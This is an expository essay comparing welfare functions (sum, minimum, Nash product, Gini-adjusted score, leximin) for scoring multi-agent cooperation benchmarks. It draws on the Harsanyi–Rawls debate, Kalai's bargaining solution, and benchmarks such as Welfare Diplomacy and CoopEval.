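# Which welfare measure should score multi-agent cooperation benchmarks

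## How cooperation benchmarks turn payoffs into a score

A cooperation benchmark is a standard test of how well AI agents do together. Several agents act in a shared environment, usually a game, and each collects its own reward, so a single play produces a list of numbers, one per agent. To rank groups of agents or find out whether a new training method helps, researchers generally reduce that list to one number, using a rule called a welfare function. The term comes from economics. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, uses "welfare" to mean an aggregate measure of how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, with no reference to wellbeing.

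Several welfare functions are in use, and they can give completely different results. Suppose five teams play the same three-role game. An agent's payoff, or return, is the total reward it collects in one episode (one complete play of the game). The payoff profile is the list of all the agents' payoffs from one joint way of playing.

| Team | Payoff profile | Sum | Minimum | Nash product | Gini-adjusted | Summed gaps (lower is better) |
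|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (36, 9, 3) | 48 | 3 | 972 | 8.67 | 66 |
| B | (2, 22, 22) | 46 | 2 | 968 | 10.89 | 40 |
| C | (7, 14, 16) | 37 | 7 | 1568 | 10.33 | 18 |
| D | (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 10 | 1000 | 10 | 0 |
| E | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The columns have these definitions:

- The sum score is the total of the agents' payoffs. Other names for it are utilitarian welfare and collective return, and the mean payoff ranks teams of equal size in the same order.
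- The minimum score is the payoff of the worst-off agent. It also goes by egalitarian welfare, or Rawlsian welfare after the philosopher John Rawls.
- The Nash product is the product of the agents' gains over their disagreement points, a disagreement point being the payoff an agent is taken to receive if cooperation fails (here zero for everyone).
- The Gini-adjusted score is the mean payoff multiplied by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all payoffs are equal and near 1 when one agent of many has everything.
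- The payoff gap is the difference between two agents' payoffs, summed here over the three pairs. It often stands in for envy, which is an agent's preference for another agent's outcome over its own, judged by its own reward function.

So A ranks first on the sum, D on the minimum, C on the Nash product and B on the Gini-adjusted score. On payoff gaps, D ties for first with E, whose members each earn a tenth as much. A researcher could also publish the profiles or several scores instead of choosing one measure.

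Two of these columns need a little more explanation. For n agents, the n-th root of the Nash product, called root Nash welfare, gives the same ranking on the scale of the payoffs themselves (about 11.6 for team C). The Gini coefficient, in the form that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give for payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, is

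$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

With three agents, the Gini-adjusted score is a weighted average, with weights of five ninths on the lowest payoff, three ninths on the middle one and one ninth on the highest. B can win even though one member gets 2, because its other two members earn enough to make up for the low weight on the top payoff.

The five profiles were invented to make the scores disagree, but trained agents can produce much the same pattern. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents on Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The group trained with the most productive method collected 1,530 apples per episode. Its richest agent ate a third of them and its poorest got none, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A second method,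 which gave agents an aversion to unequal outcomes, yielded about 12% fewer apples but split both the apples and the cleaning almost evenly. Root Nash welfare reverses the ranking, at 270 for the even group and 70 for the productive one. (The productive group scores above zero because Mohamed and colleagues add one to each payoff before multiplying, and subtract it again at the end.) Across all the settings they tried in this game, different kinds of learner had the highest sum and the highest Nash welfare.

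### What a run consists of

A benchmark run has an environment, a reward for each agent, some number of episodes, and a decision about who plays with whom. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), for example, changes the reward in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over territories called supply centres until one of them holds 18. In the new version, each player receives points every winter equal to the supply centres it controls minus the military units it keeps on the board, so disarming raises its score, provided nobody invades. The game stops after a fixed number of years and has no winner.

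In Mukobi and colleagues' main experiments, one language model plays all seven countries for ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Each model plays five games with different random seeds. A country's payoff is its points divided by the years elapsed. For each game, they combine the seven payoffs into root Nash welfare, with every disagreement point set to zero.

Other benchmarks have the same parts but differ in size. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) covers 41 language models and six games from behavioural economics. By default, it uses two groups of five players, five rounds per simulation and 50 simulations per model. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), where two players trade chips to reach a goal, the metrics include the best score each player could get without any interaction.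 That score would be a natural disagreement point, but the benchmark uses it more simply, to check whether both players beat it.

An agent's score can depend a good deal on its partners. In self-play, it plays with copies of itself or the agents it trained with, and in cross-play, with agents trained independently. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained with methods designed to produce cooperation typically kept cooperating in cross-play. In games with several ways to cooperate that favoured different players, cross-play performance dropped mildly when the agents pursued the same welfare function and sharply when they pursued different ones.

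Cross-play also produces more payoffs to score. *CoopEval* (2026) presents a grid with one payoff profile for every pairing of language models. Researchers who test a focal agent among fixed background agents must also decide whose payoffs to include in the score.

### Why the question arises only in mixed-motive games

In a team game, all agents receive the same reward. Du and colleagues point out that this makes the metric easy to choose, because the common reward (or the win rate) is the only candidate. With non-negative rewards, the sum, the minimum, the Nash product and the Gini-adjusted score all rank such teams identically. Payoff gaps are always zero, so they can't distinguish one team from another.

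In zero-sum games, at the other extreme, whatever one agent gains the others lose, so the sum of payoffs is the same however the agents play. The minimum payoff still varies, but only with how the agents divide that fixed total. Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules of Diplomacy because in the original game no player can do better without another doing worse, so measures of social welfare are of little or no use.

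Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes, with agents' interests partly agreeing and partly conflicting. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts most realistic multi-agent environments in this class. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a version about autonomous weapons, in which two rival states each choose whether to accept verifiable limits or to accelerate. Each state does best if it accelerates alone, next best if both accept limits, worse if both accelerate, and worst if it accepts limits alone.

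Illustrative payoffs for those four results are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Accelerating gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival does not accelerate, 1 instead of 0 if it does), so two self-interested states end up at (1, 1) although (3, 3) was available. Both would benefit from leaving (1, 1), but their interests conflict over who might cheat. The outcome (1, 1) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Cobben and colleagues stress that this kind of stability is different from welfare. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product are all highest at (3, 3).

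However, these measures can disagree when a payoff changes, even if both states still rank the four results in the same order. If the payoff for accelerating alone rises from 5 to 7, the sum is highest when one state exploits the other (7, compared with 6 under mutual limits), while the minimum and the Nash product are still highest under mutual limits.

The scores can also rank outcomes differently when neither player is cheating the other. Stastny and colleagues use a game in which two players want to go to a concert together but have different tastes. If both choose Bach they get (4, 1), if both choose Stravinsky they get (2, 2), and if they go separately they get nothing. Bach has the higher sum and Stravinsky the higher minimum. Their Nash products tie at 4, but choosing between them with a shared coin toss gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which have a higher product of 4.5. Both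 concerts are Nash equilibria, and at neither could one player do better without the other doing worse. A benchmark designer therefore can't rank them from the game's structure alone and has to pick a welfare function.

### Three tests for a score

Three minimal requirements can help narrow the choice. Under the Pareto test, the score must rise after any Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Impartiality requires that the score not depend on which agent gets which payoff, so (36, 9, 3) and (3, 36, 9) score the same. Under the transfer test, a version of which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving payoff from a richer agent to a poorer one without reversing their order should not lower the score. For payoff gaps, where lower is better, the score must fall after a Pareto improvement and should not rise after such a transfer.

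| Score | Pareto test | Impartiality | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Passes | Passes | Passes, but never changes |
| Minimum | Fails: can stay the same, though it never falls | Passes | Passes |
| Nash product | Passes while every agent's gain is above zero | Passes with equal disagreement points | Passes with equal disagreement points and no negative gains |
| Gini-adjusted | Passes | Passes | Passes |
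| Payoff gaps | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The Pareto test is hard to dispute, and it rules out using payoff gaps alone as a score. Every member of teams A to D earns more than every member of E, so any score that passes the test must rank E last, but payoff gaps rank it joint first. The minimum fails in a milder way. If the payoff of team C's richest member rose from 16 to 100 and the others' payoffs did not change, the minimum would stay at 7. The Nash product is zero whenever one agent gains nothing, so in that case it does not reflect improvements in the other agents' payoffs.

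Mukobi and colleagues call it desirable for the score to rise strictly with any Pareto improvement, which is the test described above. Stastny and colleagues use a weaker test, which requires only that the highest-scoring outcome allow no further Pareto improvement. They list the minimum as passing because their definition restricts it in advance to outcomes that allow no such improvement. That restriction is reasonable for an agent choosing what to aim at. A benchmark can't use it, because it has to score whatever the agents actually did, including wasteful outcomes, so the stricter test is the relevant one.

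In the transfer test, moving six units from the richest member of team A to the poorest turns (36, 9, 3) into (30, 9, 9). The sum stays at 48. The minimum rises from 3 to 9, the Nash product from 972 to 2430, and the Gini-adjusted score from 8.67 to 11.33, while the summed gaps fall from 66 to 42. The Nash product can fail this test when agents have different disagreement points, which are the payoffs they would earn without cooperating. Suppose two agents earn 36 and 9 but have disagreement points of 34 and 0. Their gains are 2 and 9, with a product of 18. Moving one unit from the richer to the poorer makes the gains 1 and 10, and the product drops to 10. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one judges fairness by what agents end up with or by what they gain from cooperating. The test also requires a unit of payoff to mean the same for both agents, which not every benchmark can assume.

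The tests don't settle how to rank teams A to D. None of the teams is a Pareto improvement on another, so the Pareto test leaves them unranked. The only two scores that pass every test without conditions disagree about team A, which the sum ranks first and the Gini-adjusted score ranks fourth.

### Outcome, ability and disposition

A payoff profile records an outcome, and a welfare function rates how good that outcome was by some standard. But people who build cooperation benchmarks often want to know whether the agents are able to reach good outcomes, or whether they are disposed to seek them.

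Research on cooperative AI was originally concerned with agents' abilities. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the research programme, describes cooperation problems as ones in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It lists the abilities that would help: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms. Mukobi and colleagues also set out to measure skills, and they treat high social welfare as the sign of those skills.

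Their own results show that this link can be loose. The benchmark's upper bound on Nash welfare comes from a hard-coded script that splits the unclaimed supply centres among the players and then disbands every unit. The script cannot negotiate or respond to anything. Among the language models they tested in 2023, GPT-4 scored highest in self-play, where its players also disarmed early and mutually. When one player switched partway through to a policy trained for conquest, it profited at the others' expense, and they kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it began to attack. The players had reached a good outcome but could not protect it. A self-play score could not have revealed this weakness because nobody attacked in self-play.

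Testing an agent in a group of its own copies can hide other differences between agents too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models in a game about averting a shared loss, points out that in such a group, an agent that responds to the stakes can produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule.

The obvious remedy is to vary the partners. For the Concordia Contest, a competition for language-model agents, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains across a wide range of environments and co-players. They define their score without a welfare function, so they don't have to compare one agent's payoff with another's. Instead, the designers decide beforehand which strategies in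 a scenario count as cooperative, and the score depends on the proportion of agents that jointly play them. The score's validity therefore depends entirely on the designers' labels, which are easier to accept in a staged dilemma about going on strike than in an open-ended task.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses disposition separately from capability, giving aversion to inequality as a helpful example and vengefulness as a harmful one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) treats cooperativeness as a scale that runs in both directions from a neutral point. Agents at one end refuse to share or coordinate even where their stated objective calls for it, and agents at the other end sacrifice that objective to accommodate others. Both ends count as bias, whereas a higher score on a welfare function is always better. In team B, one member earns 2 while its partners earn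 22 each. That member may be unlucky in its role, outmanoeuvred, or far too accommodating, and the team's total would be 46 points in each case.

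## The case for adding up the payoffs

The sum score ignores how payoffs are spread among a team's members, so team A would still score 48 if each member earned 16. The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless gave two separate arguments that impartiality requires adding up the payoffs. Both are about how to judge societies, but they also apply to benchmarks, and one fits some benchmarks better than it fits any society.

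### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, made the first argument in two pages, without any symbols. It runs as follows:

1. Someone who prefers a social system because they would be rich under it is expressing a personal preference. A moral judgment has to disregard the judge's own position.
2. To model this, suppose the judge will become one of the society's n members and has a probability of 1/n of being each of them.
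3. A rational person facing risk maximises expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Utility here is a number for how much a result matters to a person, inferred from the gambles that person would accept.
4. All positions are equally probable, so the expected utility is the plain mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n\right)$$

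The judge therefore ranks societies by their mean utility or, if they are equally large, by the sum. Harsanyi later added that the judge must value each position by the tastes of the person who occupies it. For example, whether a fish-heavy menu suits a student dormitory depends on whether the students like fish.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds gaps in this argument. Being impartial is not obviously the same as being ignorant of one's position, and ignorance doesn't obviously imply equal probabilities. Judges may also disagree about how one person's position compares with another's, and they would then arrive at different sums.

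These gaps mostly disappear when a benchmark rotates one agent through all the roles. Suppose team A consists of three copies of the same agent, and a user's copy will play each role in a third of the episodes. The user can then expect (36 + 9 + 3)/3 = 16 points per episode, compared with 15.3 for team B, 12.3 for C, 10 for D and 1 for E, so a user who wants the most points in the long run should choose A. The schedule now makes the chances equal, and nobody has to compare the tastes of different people. The economist William Vickrey sketched a version of the argument in 1945 in which everyone has the same utility function. Mongin considers that hard to accept for people, whose attitudes to risk vary, but it is a natural assumption for copies of one agent.

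The argument fails if the user's copy always plays the same role. A user whose agent is always third in the list gets 3 points per episode with team A and 10 with team D.

### The aggregation theorem

The second argument, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It concerns lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises:

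- Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. (One of these is that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.)
- The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for the group, obeys the same axioms.
- If a lottery is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for somebody, it is strictly better overall.

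It follows that the overall ranking orders outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights. Roughly, the third premise implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they give every individual the same expected utility, so the overall value can depend only on the list of expected utilities. The second premise implies that the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant) has both properties.

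The minimum, the Nash product and the Gini-adjusted score can all be higher for an option that every agent would turn down. Suppose two agents can have (4, 4) for certain, or toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each expects 5 from the coin toss, so both prefer it. The sum is also higher for the coin toss, at 10 against 8. But the minimum averages 0 under the coin toss and 4 under the certain option, the Nash product averages 0 against 16, and the Gini-adjusted score averages 2.5 against 4.

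A benchmark can avoid this by averaging each agent's payoffs before it applies the score. The coin toss then counts as (5, 5) and wins on all three. However, a mixture of two outcomes that each have a minimum of 0 now has a minimum of 5, which violates the second premise. Some of Harsanyi's critics would welcome that. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the premise because tossing a coin for a prize seems fairer than handing it to one person, even though the sum is the same.

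The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, a criticism Greaves accepts. Without a further assumption, the result is a weighted sum in which some people may count for more than others. A benchmark designer can require equal weights, but that is meaningful only if the agents' payoffs have a common unit.

### Objections from Rawls and Sen

Rawls, in *Justice as Fairness*, doubted that people who see themselves as equals would agree to a principle that could give some of them worse prospects just to raise the total. He complained that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. He also objected to Harsanyi's equal probabilities because he saw no evidence for them.

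Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied that people who choose under uncertainty can't avoid using probabilities. Someone offered either $100 if a candidate wins or $100 if the candidate loses will pick one, and the choice implies a view on which outcome is more likely. Rawls wanted people to judge a society by its worst position. Harsanyi argued that this amounts to being nearly certain of ending up in that position, which is harder to justify than assuming an equal chance of ending up in each one.

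Rawls's objections have little force against a benchmark that rotates a single user's agent, because the probabilities are known and the same user collects both the gains and the losses. The objections are much stronger when each agent works for a different user, because the user whose agent earns 3 gets no share of the 36.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices among gambles and nothing in the theorems shows that they measure how well people's lives go. If wellbeing is a curved function of these utilities, the society with the highest total utility may not have the highest total wellbeing. Harsanyi dismissed this as a dispute about terminology, and Greaves largely sides with him. She argues that words like "wellbeing" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one.

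If a benchmark's designer instructs each agent to maximise its expected points, the agent's utility is proportional to points by stipulation, and Harsanyi's reasoning leads directly to adding up the points. But points often stand for something else, such as money or food, and the benefit may then grow more slowly than the points do. If it grows with the square root of the points, the mean benefit is 3.60 for team B and 3.58 for team A, so B now ranks above A under the same argument. Harsanyi's arguments therefore support adding up utilities, and they support adding up payoffs only where the two are proportional.

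### Practical advantages

Researchers also have reasons to use the sum that don't depend on ethics. The sum needs no disagreement point, since adding a constant to one role's payoffs changes every team's total by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking. It also works with negative payoffs. If everyone's payoff fell by 10, team A would have (26, −1, −7) and a total of 18, still ahead of B's 16. The product of A's payoffs would be 182, which is positive only because the two minus signs cancel. The sum also passes the Pareto test without conditions, unlike the minimum and the Nash product.

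The sum's error bars are also simple to calculate. A researcher can treat each episode's total as one observation and divide the standard deviation of the totals by the square root of the number of episodes. This works even though the agents' payoffs within an episode affect each other, provided the episodes are independent. Unlike the minimum, the sum of the estimated payoffs is correct on average. Suppose two agents both have true mean payoffs of 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The two estimates add up to 20 on average, but the lower of them averages about 9.4.

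Many researchers use the sum of payoffs. GT-HarmBench uses it as the main measure, and Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, uses the equivalent per-capita return. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) trained a "planning agent" that gives other agents extra rewards and punishments to steer them towards cooperation. He judged the results by the sum of the agents' rewards, excluding the planner's additions.

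### CoopEval

A more recent example is *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues test what makes language models cooperate. They use four games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma works as in the weapons example, but with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
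- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest another $4 with a partner who already holds $1 of its money. The partner's business quadruples whatever it holds, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds equally. Investing and sharing gives (10, 10). If neither happens, the result is (4, 4).
- In the Public Goods Game, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

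The models play these games both unmodified and with mechanisms that could make cooperation more rewarding. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember the last three rounds. With reputation, they meet new partners each round and see those partners' recent history. A fuller version also shows the history of the partners' partners. With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them according to a published plan. With contracts, they agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does. The models themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on which to use.

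Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, counting one model with and without reasoning as two. Every model played every role against every combination of partners three times, except under reputation, where partners changed at random. Each model was told to maximise its own points. To combine the games, they rescaled the payoffs so that a player gets 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates, then averaged over match-ups and games. The average over all models is a sum score in the sense used here, and rotating models through the roles is close to Harsanyi's equal chances.

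| Mechanism | Average over all models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.321 | not computed |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population reached almost full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all the mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can, under suitable conditions, sustain the cooperative outcome in a strong form of equilibrium, so the large differences in the table were not inevitable. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that these differences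 reflect particular implementations and that other versions of reputation might do better.

The sum works well here for comparing mechanisms. By this measure, contracts recovered about 80% of the possible gain and the fuller reputation system about 23%. The scores of individual models need more care, because they measure what each model earned for itself. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts. A model can average more than 1 only if others average less, because no outcome in any of the four games has a higher total than full cooperation.

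Adding up the payoffs has a more basic weakness in the Trust Game. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, the payoffs are (0, 20), which have the same total as (10, 10). A population of models that always invested and never shared would therefore score a perfect 1 in this game, even though the investor would get 0, compared with 4 if both players defected.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

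The same problem arises with Team A, which wins on the sum although one member gets 3 of its 48 points. The sum would be the same if that member got nothing and the richest got 39. Tewolde writes that evaluators need to ask who benefits from cooperation and who bears its burdens, which a total can't show.

Defenders of the sum can reply that a larger total can always be shared out later. Team A could split its points into 16 each, which would make every member better off than in team D. Whenever one team's total is higher than another's, some division of it gives each member more than their counterpart on the other team. Even if 60% of every transfer were lost, A's highest scorer could still bring both partners up to 10 and have 16 left.

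This reply depends on the environment allowing transfers, and many environments don't. Tewolde and colleagues note that even where agents can hand things over, the recipient may value an object less than its owner does, for example because the owner is attached to it. Expecting later payments can also change how agents play, so they might not reach the total of 48 under a rule that everyone must share it.

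Even when agents can make transfers, they may not use them to even out payoffs. Contracts in *CoopEval* consist of transfers, and in the Public Goods Game they brought the average payoff to 1.438 out of a possible 1.5. That near-perfect total doesn't show how the payoffs were divided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.846, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed, while the small model Qwen3-30B averaged 1.776. The figure for Claude is very uncertain (±0.624), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

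If agents do make the transfers, the payoff profile should include them before anyone scores it. Team A would then have (16, 16, 16), which beats the other four teams on the minimum, the Nash product and the Gini-adjusted score too, so defending it wouldn't require the sum. If the agents could have shared and chose not to, a benchmark for cooperation should hardly give them credit for sharing. The reply is strongest when all three agents belong to one owner, who collects all 48 points however the agents divide them.

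## The case for scoring the worst-off agent

When agents work for different owners, cooperation is supposed to benefit every one of them, and a benchmark can check for this by scoring a team on its lowest payoff. A minimum score of 10 means that every agent got at least 10. The sum, the Nash product and the Gini-adjusted score don't guarantee such a floor. The profile (0, 30, 30) has twice the total of team D's (10, 10, 10) and also beats it on the Gini-adjusted score, by 13.3 to 10. The Nash product of (0, 30, 30) is zero, but that measure still ranks (0.1, 110, 110) above D, by 1,210 to 1,000.

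Giving neglected agents more weight in the sum may only lead to the neglect of others. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a delivery company whose AI system maximises completed deliveries and serves some locations badly. The engineers raise the reward for those locations, and the system then serves other locations badly.

### The difference principle

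The philosophical case comes from Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*. He describes society as a cooperative venture in which everyone gains from working together but each person prefers a larger share of the proceeds, which would also do as a description of a mixed-motive game. Part of his argument about the shares doesn't depend on how people choose under risk:

1. Nobody has a claim to a larger share because of the talents or social position they happened to be born with, so equal shares are the natural starting point.
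2. Some inequalities raise everyone's share. Higher rewards for entrepreneurs, for example, may lead to innovations that improve the prospects of unskilled workers, who then have no reason to object.
3. Past some point, further gains at the top stop helping the people at the bottom or start to hurt them. Those inequalities are unjust.

The best arrangement is therefore the one in which the lowest position is as high as possible. Rawls called this the difference principle. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which he gives it as an example of reciprocity.

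Much of this also applies to a payoff profile. An agent's role in a game is usually a matter of luck too. The minimum, like the difference principle, does not favour equality for its own sake. It ranks team D above team C, but if C's lowest member earned 11 instead of 7, C would rank above D even though C's payoff gaps are larger.

Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic institutions of a society, and only once equal liberties and fair opportunities were in place. He also applied it to people's long-term prospects, measured in goods such as income and opportunity. Scoring a benchmark by the lowest payoff also focuses on the worst-off, but without those conditions.

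Scoring by the minimum also requires less information than scoring by the sum. Rawls notes that we need only identify the worst-off person and know what that person would prefer, without measuring exactly how much each person gains. If the benefit of points grows with their square root, team B overtakes team A on the sum, but the ranking by the minimum stays the same under this or any other rising curve that applies to all agents alike. Harsanyi rejected maximin (the rule of making the worst result as good as possible) as a basic moral principle, but even he thought that needing less information made it a useful approximation in studies of taxation.

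### Kalai's egalitarian solution

Rawls did not think it mattered how well off people would be under the initial equal division. In bargaining theory, by contrast, the starting point is central. The economist Ehud Kalai proposed what is now called the egalitarian solution in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). For two agents with payoffs $V_1$ and $V_2$ and disagreement points $d_1$ and $d_2$, it selects the outcome with the highest value of

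$$\min\{V_1 - d_1,\; V_2 - d_2\}$$

Suppose two agents can divide 100 points, but would get 40 and 10 without a deal. The plain minimum is highest when each gets 50, so the first agent gains 10 and the second gains 40. Kalai's solution gives them 65 and 35, so each gains 25.

The disagreement points can change a benchmark's ranking. If the agent in the first role could earn 9 alone and the other two nothing, the gains would be (1, 10, 10) in team D and (27, 9, 3) in team A. Team A, which ranks third on the plain minimum, would rank first by lowest gain. Team C's lowest gain would be −2, because its first member would have done better alone.

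Kalai's version is closer than the plain minimum to the idea that cooperation should benefit everyone, because a positive score means that every agent did better than it would have without cooperating. But it also preserves any advantage an agent started with, so a designer who considers that advantage a matter of luck has a reason to prefer the plain minimum.

Kalai's solution is also resource monotonic, meaning that nobody ends up worse off when more becomes available. Suppose two agents share 12 units of fuel and both have disagreement points of zero. The first earns 1 point per unit and the second earns half a point. The sum is highest when the first agent gets all the fuel, for payoffs of (12, 0), while Kalai's solution gives (4, 4). If an upgrade then lets the second agent earn 2 points per unit, the sum is highest at (0, 24), so the first agent loses everything because its partner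 improved. Kalai's solution moves to (8, 8). Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the approach to games in which groups of players can form coalitions. They proved that, given some other weak conditions, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic.

All of this assumes that a gain of 25 means the same for both agents. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) groups the egalitarian solution with the utilitarian one because both, unlike Nash's solution, treat utilities as amounts of something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

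### Leximin

The minimum does not rise when only better-off agents gain. In the most productive Clean Up group, the poorest agent ate no apples, so the minimum would still have been zero if the other four agents had eaten twice as many.

Leximin fixes this by breaking ties. To compare two teams, a researcher sorts each team's payoffs from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones. If they are equal, the researcher compares the second-lowest payoffs, then the third-lowest, until a pair differs. Rawls described the same rule as a more general form of his principle.

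| Profile | Minimum | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 12, 12) | 10 | 1 |
| (10, 10, 40) | 10 | 2 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 10 | 3 |
| (9, 100, 100) | 9 | 4 |

The minimum can't distinguish the first three profiles, but leximin can. Leximin passes the Pareto test because any Pareto improvement moves a team up the ranking. It also passes the impartiality and transfer tests, and it is the only ranking that passes all three and stays unchanged when the same increasing function is applied to every payoff.

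Leximin doesn't change the result for the fourth profile, which still ranks below (10, 10, 10) because of a single point. It also produces a ranking rather than a number, so researchers can't average it over games or use it to measure how much better one team is than another.

Exact ties are rare, too, when payoffs are averages over many episodes. If one team's lowest average is 10.01 and another's is 10.00, leximin ranks the first team higher regardless of the other agents' payoffs. Treating close values as tied can create cycles in the ranking. Suppose differences of up to 1 count as ties, and three two-agent teams have payoffs of (10, 30), (10.8, 20) and (11.6, 12). The first team beats the second and the second beats the third, both on the higher payoff, but the third beats the first on the lower one. Rounding the payoffs beforehand avoids such cycles, although the ranking may then depend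 on where the rounding boundaries fall.

### Tiny gains and large losses

Both the minimum and leximin prefer (10, 10, 10) to (9.99, 1000, 1000). Rawls raised this objection himself, admitting that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny.

Harsanyi thought the objection was fatal. In one of his examples, a person must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so someone who judges each option by its worst possible result has to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

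That example is about decisions under risk. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls answered that maximin as a standard of fairness differs from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he defended the first without relying on the second. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, also thinks Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. On his reading, Rawls was modelling autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi was modelling an ideal of impersonality.

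Harsanyi's other examples concern fairness directly. In one, a society can spend its surplus resources either on teaching advanced mathematics to a gifted student who badly wants to learn it or on training that would slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability. Made-up payoffs might be (5, 90) for the mathematics and (6, 20) for the training, with the disabled person's payoff first. Scoring by the minimum favors the training.

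Another of Harsanyi's examples is a weaker objection to scoring the worst-off agent. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle favours the cancer patient as the less fortunate. But if the payoffs are remaining years of life, whoever goes untreated gets roughly zero. The minimum is then tied, and leximin breaks the tie by giving the drug to the healthier patient.

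Rawls answered the objection about pennies and billions by saying that such choices don't come up in a just society, because open competition and wide access to education limit inequalities, and gains at the top usually help people lower down. He answered Harsanyi's examples differently, in a reply that Harsanyi quotes in a postscript. Maximin, he said, is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for large institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi responded that health services face the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and that he saw no reason for morality to change its form above a certain number of people.

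Neither reply helps much with benchmarks. A game's designer can choose any payoffs, so the gains need not spread among the agents. Three agents playing one episode is also a small-scale case.

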